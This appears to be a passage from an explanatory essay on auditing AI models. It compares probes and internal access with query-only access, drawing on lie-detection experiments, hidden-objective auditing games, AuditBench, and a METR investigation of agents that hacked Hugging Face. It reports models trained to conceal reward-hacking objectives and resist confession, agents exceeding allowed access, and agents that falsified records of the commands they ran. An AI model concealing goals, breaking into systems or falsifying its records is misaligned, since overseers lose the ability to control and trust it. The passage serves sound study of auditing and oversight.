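| These and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| These and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Most of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. The probe's size mattered little, and with 3,000 transcripts, making it 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to its score.

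The figures for text alone underestimate what an auditor could do with the text. The probe received the text as word counts compressed into 129 numbers, and could not be used to check facts such as whether Bishkek is a city. Since the lies in this task were wrong answers to factual questions, an auditor with an encyclopaedia could have caught nearly all of them. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may do better with the same resources.

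The figures for hidden layers may overstate how well probes detect lying. The models received the instruction to deceive before they replied, so their internal activity may partly reflect that instruction. A probe that detected the instruction would do well in this test even if it detected little about lying itself.

The results on other kinds of lies fit this explanation. Goyal and colleagues tested the probes, without retraining them, on models that denied knowing an answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, changed their usual answer when a user stated such a purpose, or misdescribed their own character. With all the training data and full access to the models, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. On average, training on more transcripts made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse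 at recognising new kinds of lies. For the one model tested on all three kinds, the AUROC fell least on the misdescriptions, where the model could again be instructed to lie.

The difference between 0.99 and 0.67 is larger than it may look. Suppose the suspicion scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. A probe set to catch 90% of lies would also flag about 2% of honest replies if its AUROC were 0.99, and about 75% if it were 0.67. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect could not rely on such a probe, even with full access.

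### Hidden objectives

A better-known argument for internal access comes from an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training in ways the developers did not intend. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for.

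*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only send queries failed. This is some evidence that deeper access helps, but only one team was limited to queries, and it lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two it needed. A team with both could find the objective by searching the training data rather than by studying the model's internal activity.

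*AuditBench* is a much larger test of the same kind, with language models as the auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained these models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per investigation.

With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. One made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. When a second language model wrote many varied texts for it to continue, the success rate rose to 58%. Without the second model, the tool made almost no difference because the auditor often didn't use it. An outsider with only a chat window can't make the model continue raw text, so "black-box" covers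 quite different levels of access.

Tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on some of the easier models, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on models that had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. One tool pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, but models treated this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, which wasted the auditor's time. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool added more than about 2 points, whether or not it used internal activity.

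Better tools or auditors could produce different results. *AuditBench* included activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. In the paper that introduced them, *Activation Oracles* (2025), they matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks in which a model kept a secret. It is also uncertain how well these results apply to faults that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers use narrow training to plant the behaviours they test for, and that results can vary a lot with the training method.

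### Why the small clinical models gave a different answer

For the small clinical networks, Liu and Yang found no measurable benefit from seeing the weights once the auditor could request predictions. The parity-gap experiment suggests the same thing, because in both cases the auditor was trying to learn how a small model's outputs depend on its few inputs, and queries can largely show this.

A swapped answer is different because the reply doesn't contain the information the auditor needs. The same approval can be honest for one applicant and false for another. Some lies can't be detected from the reply alone either. "I don't know" reads the same whether or not the model knows the answer, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its answers to the same question in a neutral setting.

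A hidden objective affects a model's outputs, but perhaps only for inputs that the auditor never thinks to try. One of the models in *AuditBench* gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that used internal activity helped. When the auditor made the model write the user's side of the conversation instead, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then knew which queries to try, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

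### The access auditors actually get

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside investigation, for which two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

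The audit therefore relied mostly on stored outputs, though unusually rich ones. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The data they first received were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice, which led them to expand and revise their findings. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they saw were small tests, but these cases show that an audited system may falsify its own records without its provider's help.

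METR's investigators also write that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

The public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account for matters outside the agreed scope. METR did not check the company's report on the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that report is 37 pages long and covers events from before the attack to the days after it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, because models sometimes received rewards after exploiting their environment.

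The law did not force OpenAI to disclose much. Goyal and colleagues note that California's frontier AI law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines too narrowly to include this attack. A prosecutor can demand more, and in August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

Other laws limit what auditors can ask for. Cen and Alur point out that California's privacy act doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that audits under the EU's Digital Services Act must protect confidential information. But the EU act also gives some researchers special access to platforms' data and systems.

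Queries and surrogates can also conflict with a provider's terms of service. Providers have a reason to restrict the use of a model's outputs, because customers can use queries to copy the model. A broadly worded ban on training models on outputs could cover an auditor's surrogate, even if she never sells it or shows it to anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal protection, or "safe harbors", for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

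Auditors could have deeper access without being given the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that would let auditors run white-box calculations on the provider's servers. An interface that is both flexible and secure is hard to design, because some results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could instead work on site, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities.

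### When a provider refuses

If a provider refuses deeper access, the auditor can still publish a report, but she has to claim less. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can claim. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company tells her, and her conclusions mainly cover one system. At the highest, she can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice and say that the top two are not yet feasible. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

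Whether refusing queries hurts the provider depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit's starting hypothesis to a legal presumption, which stands until there is enough evidence against it. Suppose the law allows the lender a gap of 10 points. After 500 queries, the auditor measures a gap of 12 points, with a margin of error of about 9, and the lender refuses to answer any more. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor hasn't proved a violation, and refusing has helped the lender. If the law presumes a violation, the same result counts against the lender, which then has a reason to allow more queries. But under that rule, a compliant lender with few applicants in one group might be unable to prove its compliance however much access it gave.
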